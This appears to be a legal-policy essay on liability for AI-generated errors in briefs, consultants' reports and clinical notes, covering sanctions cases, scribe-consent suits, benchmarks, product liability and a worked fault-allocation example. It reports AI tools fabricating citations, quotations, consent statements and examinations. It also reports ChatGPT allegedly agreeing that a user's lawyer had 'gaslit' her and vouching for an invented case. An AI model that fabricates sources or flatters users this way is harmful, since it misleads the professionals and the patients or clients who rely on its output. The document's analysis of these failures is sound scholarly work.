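In American law firms, the duty to supervise is part of the professional code. Under Model Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the code. A lawyer who directly supervises another must also make reasonable efforts to see that the other lawyer complies. Supervisors are responsible for a colleague's breach itself if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to prevent or limit the damage and did nothing.

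Rule 5.3 applies the same scheme to help from nonlawyers. Since 2012 its title has referred to nonlawyer "assistance" instead of "assistants", which makes it easier to apply to outside services, including software. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 accordingly tells managers to set clear policies on generative AI and supervisors to make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained in it. In *Farris*, a staff member produced the first draft with CoCounsel, and the lawyer had a duty to supervise that work as well as to check his own brief.

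Neither rule makes a supervisor automatically responsible for every mistake. A partner has probably complied if an associate secretly uses a chatbot despite training and spot checks, but probably has not if the partner never asked how the associate produces a ten-page brief in an afternoon. In most states the rules bind individual lawyers and not firms, so a state bar that finds poor supervision usually has to identify a person who was supposed to provide it. New York and New Jersey extend the duty to firms as well.

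Courts can hold the firm responsible more directly. Under Rule 11, a law firm must share responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers or employees unless there are exceptional circumstances. In *Mata*, the judge applied this rule and made the firm jointly liable for the $5,000 penalty. The lawyer who did the research had told the court that the firm's legal database did not give him the federal cases he needed. The firm later expanded its subscription and arranged training, which suggests that it recognised its part in the problem. In *In re Martin* (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Illinois made a lawyer and his firm jointly responsible for a $5,500 sanction over fake citations in a filing.

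*Lacey* shows why it can make sense to sanction firms without sanctioning individuals. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief without knowing that AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The failure happened at the handover between the firms, and the firms were in the best position to set rules for handovers.

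English judges have also considered the responsibility of people other than the signer. In *Ayinde*, the High Court called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

### Whether a written policy protects the firm

*Johnson v. Dunn* is the best evidence that a policy can help. Judge Manasco released a firm that had restricted ChatGPT before the error. The firm had also responded to the error by bringing in outside lawyers to look for similar ones in its other cases. A policy written afterwards would have been much weaker evidence that the firm had tried to prevent the error.

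There are limits on what other firms can take from this. Manasco was using the court's inherent power, which requires a finding of bad faith, and it is hard to accuse a firm of bad faith when it tried to prevent the misconduct. Under Rule 11, the firm would have had to show exceptional circumstances, and a written AI policy may not count as exceptional now that many firms have one. The policy also did not protect the head of the practice group.

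The firm's policy controlled which tools lawyers could use, but it did not prevent the error, because a partner ignored it and nobody checked the citations he added. A rule that somebody must open every cited case before filing, whoever added it, would have caught the fakes even if nobody knew he had used ChatGPT. When a firm offers its policy as a defence, the court should ask what the firm did to check that people followed it. Useful evidence would include records of citation checks, or an occasion when the firm stopped a filing because nobody had checked the citations.

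### What a contract can recover

Consultants' reports are often not signed by a licensed professional, and the client relies on the company's name. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic work. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

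In October 2025 the department published a corrected version that disclosed Deloitte's use of a generative AI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge argued that readers could not trust recommendations made on such a basis, particularly because the original had not disclosed the use of AI.

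A partial refund is reasonable if the analysis was independent of the false references, since the client still received most of what it paid for. But an outside reader would need the references to check that independence. Correcting a footnote takes minutes, but showing that a conclusion never depended on the missing source means going back through the analysis, and the firm that did the original work has an interest in the result.

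In this dispute, Deloitte was the deploying organisation because it chose the tool and decided how its staff would check the results. It repaid the department without anyone having to prove which employee pasted in the references or how the model invented them. A contract has this advantage over a professional code because the client pays for a result and the company has to sort out its internal responsibilities itself. However, the refund went to the department, and a jobseeker affected by a decision based on the report would have no claim under the department's contract with Deloitte.

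A client can write contracts that make such disputes easier to resolve. It can require the consultant to disclose AI use before delivery, supply a copy of every cited source, and repay a fixed part of the fee if a source does not exist. The client's own staff should then open some of the sources. In this case, the department accepted the report without catching the errors, and an academic found them after publication.

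### A disputed sentence about consent

Sometimes the organisation may have supplied the false words itself. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a patient in San Diego alleges that a clinic recorded his July 2025 appointment with an AI scribe called Abridge without asking him. He found out by reading his notes, which stated that he had been advised of the recording and had consented. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the complaint alleges Abridge inserted such statements automatically.

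The patient filed the proposed class action in November 2025. He wants damages, corrections to medical records and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. According to a news story on ArcaMax, the complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and it cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million, far more than any sanction a court has imposed over a fake citation.

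Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. The case was still open when patients brought similar claims against two other Californian health systems in 2026 (EMARKETER, *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*). In September, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) still treated the allegation as unresolved, and no ruling or settlement has been publicly reported since. Another suit over the same product, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, followed in November (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the claims.

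If the consent sentence is false, responsibility depends on how it got there. The tool maker may have built it into the product as standard text, in which case the hospital should have noticed it when testing the scribe. The hospital may have added it to its own template, or the clinician may have typed it or clicked a button to insert it. But the sentence may be true, and the patient may have forgotten a brief question at the start of the visit.

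Standard wording is common and can be harmless. The University of Calgary, for instance, suggests a sentence recording that the doctor informed the patient about the scribe, to be used when the patient has agreed. Such wording becomes dangerous when it appears in the note whether or not the conversation took place. In a survey of British GPs, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 37 percent of those using scribes said they did not routinely seek consent. The sample was not representative, but a scribe that added a consent sentence by default would have put a false statement into many of those doctors' notes.

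The recording might not settle the dispute either. Doctors are supposed to ask before they switch the scribe on, so a recording without the question fits both accounts. According to the complaint, the clinic told the patient that the vendor might keep the file for about a month before deleting it. A hospital could avoid this uncertainty by having the clinician repeat the patient's answer once the recording starts, and by leaving the consent line blank until the clinician fills it in.

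The clinician would still share the fault for signing a false sentence. They were in the room and did not need a transcript to know whether the question had been asked. But if the software put the same sentence in every note, people would soon stop reading it, and the hospital could have foreseen that.

### What the safeguards cost and how they fail

An organisation can have documents checked in several ways, before or after people sign them. In the table, the figures for a brief assume 30 citations and ten minutes to check each, and the sampling figure assumes six minutes a note. The figure for protected time comes from simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite.

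| Safeguard | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every citation | Five hours for a brief with 30 citations | It misses an important case that the draft left out, and most clinical notes have no citations to check |
| A second reader | Up to as much time again as the first reader spent | Each reader assumes that the other one checked |
| Sampling signed documents | Two hours a week for 20 notes | Most individual errors get through, and the reviewer needs the recordings |
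| Click-through attestation | A few seconds a document, plus a change to the software | People click without reading |
| Protected review time | 90 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 notes | Extra time does not restore a forgotten detail, and a busy clinic will be tempted to fill it with patients |

Checking every citation is the obvious place for law firms to start. Five hours is a lot for a solo lawyer on a small case, but the lawyer already owes the court that work, and it takes less time if the brief cites fewer cases. The firm can easily prove it did the check by saving a copy of each case with the quoted passage marked. The mistakes that remain are mostly errors of judgment, such as missing a better authority, which lawyers made long before AI.

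A second reader helps most when the two readers do different jobs. If one opens the sources while the other reads for sense, neither can assume that the other has done their check for them. In *Johnson*, having more people look at the motions did not make them safer. A second reader is less useful in a clinic, because a colleague who was not at the appointment can only compare the note with the transcript, and would not notice if the scribe had misheard the name of a drug.

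Checking a sample of notes mainly tests the tool and the organisation's procedures. If an AI scribe adds an examination that never happened to 5 percent of a clinic's notes, a reviewer who checks 20 random notes has a 36 percent chance of finding no false examinations. With 60 notes, that chance falls to about 5 percent. A monthly check of 60 notes would catch a repeated fault reasonably soon, but it would do little for patients whose notes fell outside the sample. The hospital has to keep recordings long enough for the check and tell its doctors and the vendor what it finds.

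The auditor general recommended click-through attestation, which is the cheapest option and the easiest to get around. After the fake citations in *Wadsworth*, the law firm added a box to its AI platform that lawyers tick to acknowledge the tool's limits and their own obligations. Such a box reminds people of the rule but doesn't give them more time or better evidence, and the reminder probably has little effect after many clicks. Doctors already press a button to sign a note, so a second button to confirm that they have reviewed it may give a hospital no new information.

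The click can also shift blame without reducing errors. After an error, the hospital can produce a record of the doctor attesting that she reviewed the note, even if its schedule left her only 30 seconds to do so. Ontario could make the attestation more useful by asking about specific facts the signer knows first-hand, such as whether there was a physical examination, which drug the doctor prescribed, and whether the patient agreed to the recording. Answering would take a doctor perhaps 15 seconds per note, or five minutes for 20 notes. She could still answer carelessly, but she would have to look at the facts most likely to hurt someone if they were wrong.

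An organisation that requires attestations should also check how quickly people sign them. At about 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed, a 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read. If the software's log shows a doctor routinely signing such notes in five seconds, the hospital has evidence that the doctor is not reviewing them. If it does nothing, it shares responsibility for the errors that follow, even though the doctor attested to the review.

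Protected review time is the most expensive safeguard for a clinic, and the one that most directly addresses why doctors miss errors. Ninety minutes a day would replace four or five twenty-minute appointments, and few hospitals would buy a scribe if it meant losing that many. A cheaper option is to set aside two minutes right after each visit, or 40 minutes a day, while the doctor still remembers what the patient said.

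## Judging the tool maker

The lawyer in *Farris* lost his fee and was removed from the case, but Thomson Reuters, whose software wrote the three false quotations, was not held responsible for them. The law article *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) focuses on this asymmetry and predicts a verdict against a legal AI company on similar facts within five years. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a similar case from October 2026, in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

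The explanation is partly procedural. Judges can sanction the lawyers, firms and parties who appear before them, but a company that sold one of them an AI subscription is not before the court. To hold the tool maker responsible, someone who lost money or was injured has to sue it separately.

As of early December 2026, no lawyer, doctor or other professional is publicly known to have sued a tool maker over an error in a document that the professional signed. The most similar suits come from other people. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, for example, concerns a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

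Lawyers have practical reasons not to sue the tool maker. The median sanction in Vaquill's data was $3,000, far less than a suit against a large software company would cost. The lawyer would first have to prove that he filed something he had not checked, and the judge might not want him to pass on a penalty that was meant to deter him.

### Four possible claims

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. For an alleged design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Comparing designs is close to judging whether the engineers took enough care, so strict liability for design defects is less strict than it sounds. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, courts moved toward this approach after the Third Restatement,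 an influential summary of American product liability law published in 1998.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant challenges the tool's instructions rather than its design. They have to show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk, did not warn users adequately, and could have prevented the harm with a proper warning.

An express warranty is a specific factual promise that a seller makes about a product and that becomes part of the bargain. The buyer has to prove that the product failed to do what the seller promised, but does not have to prove carelessness or describe a better design. A claim for breach of contract works similarly, but the promises are in the subscription agreement, which the maker normally drafts.

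A tool maker's liability depends as much on the kind of loss as on the kind of error. In most US states, someone who has lost only money generally cannot recover it through product liability and has to rely on contract or another claim. A fined lawyer and an opponent who paid for hours of searching have both lost only money. A patient whose doctor withheld aspirin because of an invented allergy may have suffered a physical injury. Product liability therefore suits errors in clinical notes better than errors in briefs.

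### The argument for strict liability

Austin Litle and colleagues propose an "Architectural Defect Doctrine" for legal AI. They argue that selling a language model, which generates text partly by chance, for high-stakes legal research is a design defect if the maker could feasibly have offered a system that fabricates nothing. They also propose breach of warranty and failure to warn as independent grounds for liability.

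The maker's obvious reply is that the lawyer should have checked. The article treats the lawyer's failure to check as comparative fault, which reduces what the maker pays, rather than as a superseding cause, which would end the maker's responsibility. That seems right, because a later mistake usually ends an earlier party's responsibility only if nobody could have expected it, and a company that tells its users to verify everything expects that some of them will not.

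Whether a feasible alternative exists is harder to judge. That depends partly on how often these tools make errors and partly on which errors their makers could prevent.

### How often legal AI tools go wrong

The best-known test of commercial products is now dated. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, and the general model GPT-4 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They registered their method in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. The legal products hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent accurately.

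For these rates, Magesh and colleagues counted any false statement, not just invented cases, and any false claim that a source supported a point. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, while Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion decision that the Supreme Court had overruled. Some test questions contained a false premise, such as one that misstated Justice Ginsburg's position on same-sex marriage. Lawyers probably ask fewer such questions, so the rate in everyday use may have been lower.

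All three products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and gives the language model the documents it finds. This helps, but a legal search can return a passage that matches the question perfectly yet comes from the wrong state or states a rule that a court has since replaced. The model then writes a fluent answer based on the wrong document.

Newer tests mostly cover other systems. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers but left out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested general models that had no search tool. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave general models web and case-law search and up to three hours for each question.

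| Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues (2024 products) | Three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters | Hallucinations in 17 to 33% of answers |
| Vals AI (October 2025) | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT | All four within four points of each other, and ahead of the lawyers on accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues (May 2026) | 21 general models without search | On tasks that required finding cases, 20 models gave misleading answers over 94% of the time |
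| Drozdov and colleagues (October 2026) | 13 general models with search | The best model answered 42.9% of 413 questions fully correctly |

The 42.9 percent comes from a demanding test in which an answer failed if it missed a single required element or if one of its cited sources did not check out. The best model scored 85.4 percent with partial credit. Without search, the same model's fully correct answers fell to 8.7 percent. Stronger models have come out since.

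None of these results gives an error rate for CoCounsel, the product in *Farris*. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the Magesh study did not include it. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, found that tests of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks and cover few products. A lawyer choosing a tool therefore has little evidence of its accuracy beyond the maker's own figures. The maker can test its product at any time, so it should bear more blame than a customer for not knowing how often the product fails.

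### Which fabrications a maker can prevent

A maker can prevent false quotations with ordinary software that compares every quoted passage with its cited source, character by character, and blocks or flags any that do not match. The court in *Farris* found the false quotations by making this comparison. A legal publisher is well placed to do the same, and to check whether a cited case exists, because it already holds the text of the decisions.

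A claimant would want to know whether CoCounsel ran such a check, and whether the lawyer's office used the software in a way that bypassed it. If the product had no such check, the design claim would be strong, because adding one is cheap and would leave the drafting feature intact.

It is much harder to stop a tool from misdescribing what a real case decided. Of the 2,203 court matters in the tracker that Demir cites, 933 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Demir used 5,314 passages from US court opinions to test whether AI models notice when no suitable authority is available. Each model had to choose from a list the holding of a cited case, meaning the point that the case decided. In 1,670 items the correct holding was missing, so the right answer was "none of these".

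The six generative models still chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Demir also tried four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them chose a wrong holding in 30 percent, but it rejected every option in 26.2 percent of the items that did contain the right answer. Accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations.

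Halving the errors is worth doing, and a tool maker would struggle to argue that it costs too much, since one decision model matched the best generative model on the standard version of the test at about one fifty-fifth of the cost. But a tool with half the errors would still fall well short of one that fabricates nothing.

Checking a finished document is no easier. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5, released in 2025, caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55 percent. These figures imply that about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A lawyer who had to investigate all the false alarms might soon stop reading the warnings.

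A conventional search engine does not fabricate anything because it only displays existing documents, but it does not draft briefs, so a court would probably call it a different product, not an alternative design. The strict-liability argument is therefore strongest in a narrower form than Austin Litle and colleagues give it. A maker should be liable for an invented case or quotation that a mechanical check would have caught, but liable for misreadings only if its tool makes them clearly more often than a competent rival's.

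Makers of AI scribes face a similar choice. No database can confirm what a patient said, but the software could leave the examination section blank unless something in the transcript supports it. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. That is a design problem regardless of how carefully the doctor reads the notes.

### Warnings and the professional in the middle

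The learned intermediary doctrine comes from cases about prescription drugs. A drug company normally meets its duty to warn by adequately informing the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient. The company then does not have to warn patients directly. A tool maker could argue by analogy that it only has to warn the lawyer or doctor who signs the document.

The doctrine changes who must receive the warning, but the warning still has to be adequate. Doctors can look up a drug's side effects and how often they occurred in trials, but buyers of legal AI rarely get comparable figures. Austin Litle and colleagues add that the defence should fail where the maker's marketing suppressed the lawyer's own assessment of the risk.

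A tool maker's marketing can weaken its warnings. Thomson Reuters has told lawyers that they can easily avoid AI errors by verifying any material before it goes to a court. But its *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom* claims accuracy above 95 percent for AI built on curated legal databases, compared with 60 to 70 percent for public AI. A lawyer who believes that claim has less reason to verify the material.

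A claimant would still have to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. By 2026 most lawyers had heard of fake citations, so a general notice that AI makes mistakes might have added nothing. According to *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* (Berman, 2026), the lawyer in *Farris* told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had not used it this way for an appeal before. A specific warning might have helped him more, such as a notice that the software can put quotation marks around words that are not in the cited case.

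Terms that require human review can fairly make a lawyer responsible for a false quotation, because the lawyer can open the case and check. They are less convincing for an AI scribe if the maker deletes the recording and leaves the doctor with nothing to check against. After experiments such as Biro's, a maker that relies on review by doctors knows, or should know, that they will miss many errors. The review can reduce the maker's share of the responsibility without removing it.

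### Advertising and disclaimers

LexisNexis once advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", as quoted by LLRX. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw tool "to nearly zero", according to Magesh and colleagues. These statements are good candidates for an express warranty because a buyer can test them, unlike a vague claim that a product is reliable.

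However, LexisNexis's promise was about "linked citations", and a link to a real case is genuine even if the sentence beside it misdescribes the decision. On a narrow reading, the company could have kept its promise in many of the answers that Magesh and colleagues counted as hallucinations.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a seller cannot make an express promise and then cancel it with a contradictory disclaimer. Austin Litle and colleagues rely on this rule to argue that a tool maker's terms of service cannot cancel the promises in its advertising. Their argument could fail if a court decides that an online subscription is a service, which the code does not cover. It could also fail if the contract states that it contains the whole agreement, because a court may then refuse to consider earlier advertisements.

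Contracts also limit how much a successful claimant can collect. According to *Non-Product Defense Case Library*, an unsigned digest, the law firm Jones Walker found that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their liability. The figure is second-hand, but caps are common in software contracts.

A contractual cap on the maker's liability binds the hospital or law firm that accepted it. A patient who never agreed to the cap can sue the maker in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs outside contract. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* proposes a broader route, arguing that strict liability originally rested on a warranty in tort. A product breaks this warranty by malfunctioning in a way that frustrates its users' expectations. Neither disclaimers nor the lack of a contract with the maker limits the warranty. An AI scribe that records an examination nobody performed would be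 an easy example of a malfunction.

### Whether a draft is a product

American courts traditionally did not treat software as a product, and they have been even more reluctant to apply product liability to ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

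Austin Litle and colleagues rely on the chart cases because companies mass-produce legal AI, like charts, for professionals who depend on it. The comparison works for the software but less well for an individual draft, which the system writes for one client, much as a junior lawyer would.

Some courts now look at the particular feature that the claimant says is defective, rather than at the tool as a whole. Drug & Device Law (2025) traces this "defect-specific" approach to litigation in California over teenagers' addiction to social media. In March 2026 a jury found for the plaintiff in a case over the design of Meta's algorithm, which Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* calls a watershed. Under this approach, a tool's failure to check quotations looks like a defective feature, whereas a poor legal argument that it writes looks like expression.

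Holding the tool maker liable may be harder in health care, although injuries there fit product liability better. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that courts hesitate to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only informs or advises. An AI scribe that drafts a note for a doctor to approve could count as this kind of software.

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, rather than strict liability, as the main basis for claims against companies that develop foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products, because it is the most flexible claim available. Under negligence, the claimant has to show that the maker did not take reasonable care. The choice between negligence and strict liability may make little difference when a tool fails to check quotations, because a company that sells legal drafting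 software without comparing quotations with its own database would struggle to show that it had been careful.

### What the new laws change

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the blog KI Codex explains. Older products stay under the previous rules. The directive also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there.

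A claimant under the directive does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a court orders the maker to disclose evidence and it does not, the court can presume that the product was defective. This would help a patient who cannot see how an AI scribe produced a sentence. Makers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

The directive will do little for signers. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as personal injury, damage to private property or destroyed personal data. Financial loss alone does not qualify, so a lawyer could not use the directive to recover a fine. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so makers could argue that an error lies in the text and not in the software.

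California's AB 316 law, which bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously, affects tool makers less than its publicity suggests. The maker of a drafting tool can still argue that the professional who signed the document failed to check it, so it does not need the banned defence. The ban matters more when a system deals directly with the public and no professional reviews its output.

### General chatbots and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

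The most prominent suit over AI-written legal documents involves a general chatbot and a user who was not a lawyer. According to Nippon Life's complaint (2026), a woman settled her disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and fired him after the chatbot agreed. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon blames ChatGPT for more than 60 filings in two lawsuits and for a fabricated citation.

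Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided an abuse of the courts and practised law without a licence. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that users are responsible for misusing ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, and alleges that the company knew about the chats through its monitoring. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling has been publicly reported since.

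OpenAI has the stronger argument on interference unless Nippon can prove that someone at the company knew about this woman's settlement. That argument would not defeat a design-defect claim, which does not depend on intent, but Nippon did not plead one. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that it should have. The post proposes that a chatbot should refuse to give conclusions about a user's own legal situation and should state what it does not know about the court and the local rules. Even with a design-defect claim, Nippon would face the rule against recovering purely financial losses, because its losses are mostly legal fees.

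OpenAI's terms of use may help it less than they appear to. The complaint says that OpenAI first prohibited tailored legal advice on 29 October 2025, many months after the woman began using ChatGPT for her case. The Stanford post dates the change to October 2024, which would put it before her first filing. If the complaint is right, OpenAI cannot rely on that prohibition for most of 2025. The post argues that, whichever date is right, changing the terms cannot cure a design defect.

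Refusing to give conclusions about particular cases can make sense for a public chatbot, but it would ruin a tool for lawyers, who need those conclusions and are trained to question them. A professional tool should instead check its citations and quotations against the sources it comes with. A general chatbot should at least look up a case before citing it, or say clearly that it has not.

The maker of a professional tool should usually bear more responsibility for an invented quotation than the maker of a general chatbot would for the same error. The toolmaker chose the task, charged for doing it, and normally holds the documents needed to check the result. A chatbot's maker has promised less and cannot foresee every use, although the difference shrinks if it advertises the chatbot's bar exam results. When the lawyers in *Mata* filed their brief in 2023, OpenAI was offering a general chatbot,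 not a legal research service, and most of the fault was the lawyers'. But it should count against OpenAI that ChatGPT gave an assurance that an invented case was real without looking it up.

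## Dividing the loss: a worked case

When a jury finds the signer, the hospital and the tool maker all at fault, how much each pays also depends on the state, who employs the signer, and which of the three has any money.

In this invented case, a doctor at a hospital clinic sees a patient with a swollen leg and suspects a blood clot. He says he will give her an injection of a blood thinner, then says he will wait for the scan instead. The AI scribe's note records the injection as given, and the doctor signs it. That evening the scan confirms the clot. A second doctor reads the note, believes the patient has already had her dose for the day, and schedules the next one for the morning. Overnight, part of the clot travels to her lungs. She survives with lasting damage, and her loss comes to $400,000.

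Suppose the jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the doctor who signed, 30 percent on the hospital and 20 percent on the tool maker. The doctor knew better than anyone whether he had given the injection. The hospital had heard complaints that the scribe missed spoken corrections and had not warned its staff. The maker's software kept the doctor's first statement and dropped his correction. The jury finds the second doctor blameless, because nothing in front of her contradicted the note. Another jury might choose quite different percentages. The maker is a small company that can pay only $20,000.

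### From percentages to dollars

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, including the patient if she was careless, and each bears that percentage of the loss. Here the doctor's share is $200,000, the hospital's $120,000 and the maker's $80,000. If the jury had assigned 10 percent to the patient, perhaps because she wrongly told the second doctor that she had received the injection, she would lose $40,000. Under the harsher rule of contributory negligence, she would get nothing, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). Many states compromise by barring a claimant only when her own fault reaches 50 or 51 percent.

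Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The doctor and the hospital pay their shares in full, but the maker pays $20,000 of its $80,000. The patient collects $340,000 and does not recover the other $60,000.

Joint and several liability lets her collect the whole $400,000 from any one of the three. She would probably choose the hospital. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. The hospital can recover $200,000 from the doctor but only $20,000 from the maker, so the hospital and doctor must absorb the remaining $60,000 of the maker's share. US courts and statutes usually divide such a shortfall in proportion to the remaining parties' fault, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Because the doctor's and hospital's shares of fault are 50% and 30%, the doctor bears another $37,500 and the hospital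 another $22,500.

Joint and several liability can make a defendant who did little wrong pay for the whole loss. The law firm Kennedys describes a California case, *Sills*, in which a jury found the city of Los Angeles 22 percent responsible for an injury. The driver who was mostly to blame had no money, so the city had to pay the whole $2.16 million, though its own share was about $475,000. California voters changed the rule in 1986.

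Most states now mix the two systems. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026, lists 7 states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability, and 29 with a mixture. In a typical mixed state, only a defendant above a certain percentage of fault can owe the full amount.

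Malpractice suits sometimes have their own rules. The American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026) shows that Illinois normally limits a defendant who is less than 25 percent at fault to its own share, but in medical malpractice cases any negligent party can be liable for the whole loss. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and makes each defendant pay only its own share of the rest. If $300,000 of the patient's loss were economic, she could lose at most $20,000 because the maker couldn't pay, which is its 20 percent share of the other $100,000.

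Contribution is not available everywhere either. Alabama generally does not allow it, although Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note an exception in malpractice cases, where one defendant can seek indemnity from another whose negligence was the main cause of the injury.

### If the hospital employs the doctor

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for what their employees do wrong at work, even when the employer itself was careful. If the hospital employs the doctor, it owes his 50 percent as well as its own 30, or $320,000. That protects the patient if the doctor has no money. It doesn't cover the maker's missing $60,000 in a state with pure several liability, because the maker is a supplier, not an employee.

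In a mixed state, however, the doctor's employment can decide whether she recovers that $60,000. Pennsylvania makes a defendant liable for everything once its fault reaches 60 percent. Neither the doctor at 50 percent nor the hospital at 30 reaches that threshold alone. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45 and held that the combined 64 percent met the threshold. By the same reasoning, the hospital here would be responsible for 80 percent of the fault if it employs the doctor, and would owe the full $400,000.

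Many doctors who work in hospitals are contractors, which gives hospitals an argument against paying for their mistakes. Patients rarely know whether their doctor is a contractor or an employee. In malpractice suits, West Virginia Code's *Several liability* limits each defendant to its own share of the damages but still allows a hospital to be held liable for its employees' mistakes. If a doctor appeared to be the hospital's agent but was not, the hospital can be held vicariously liable only if the doctor has less than $1 million of insurance for the injury.

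A contract might also cap the maker's liability to the hospital at $10,000. If the cap covers contribution claims and the patient collects the full $400,000 from the hospital in a state with joint and several liability, the hospital can recover $10,000 from the maker and bears the remaining $390,000. The patient never agreed to the cap, so she could instead collect $20,000 from the maker and $380,000 from the hospital.

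| Rule | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Maker pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, independent doctor | $200,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, independent doctor | $237,500 | $142,500 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, employed doctor | $0 | $320,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, employed doctor, $10,000 cap | $0 | $390,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

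The last two rows apply if the hospital does not ask its employee for the money back. The cap makes no difference in the third row because the hospital has paid nothing on the maker's behalf.

With a maker this poor, the cap costs the hospital at most $10,000. If the maker could pay its full $80,000, the cap would cost the hospital $70,000. A hospital buying from a large software company should therefore bargain hard over the cap, and one buying from a start-up should worry more about whether the company has insurance. An indemnity, in which the maker promises to cover the hospital's losses, is also worth only as much as the maker can pay.

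### Who could have avoided the harm most cheaply

Percentages of fault divide a loss according to how badly each party behaved. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued that the law should instead put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to avoid the next one.

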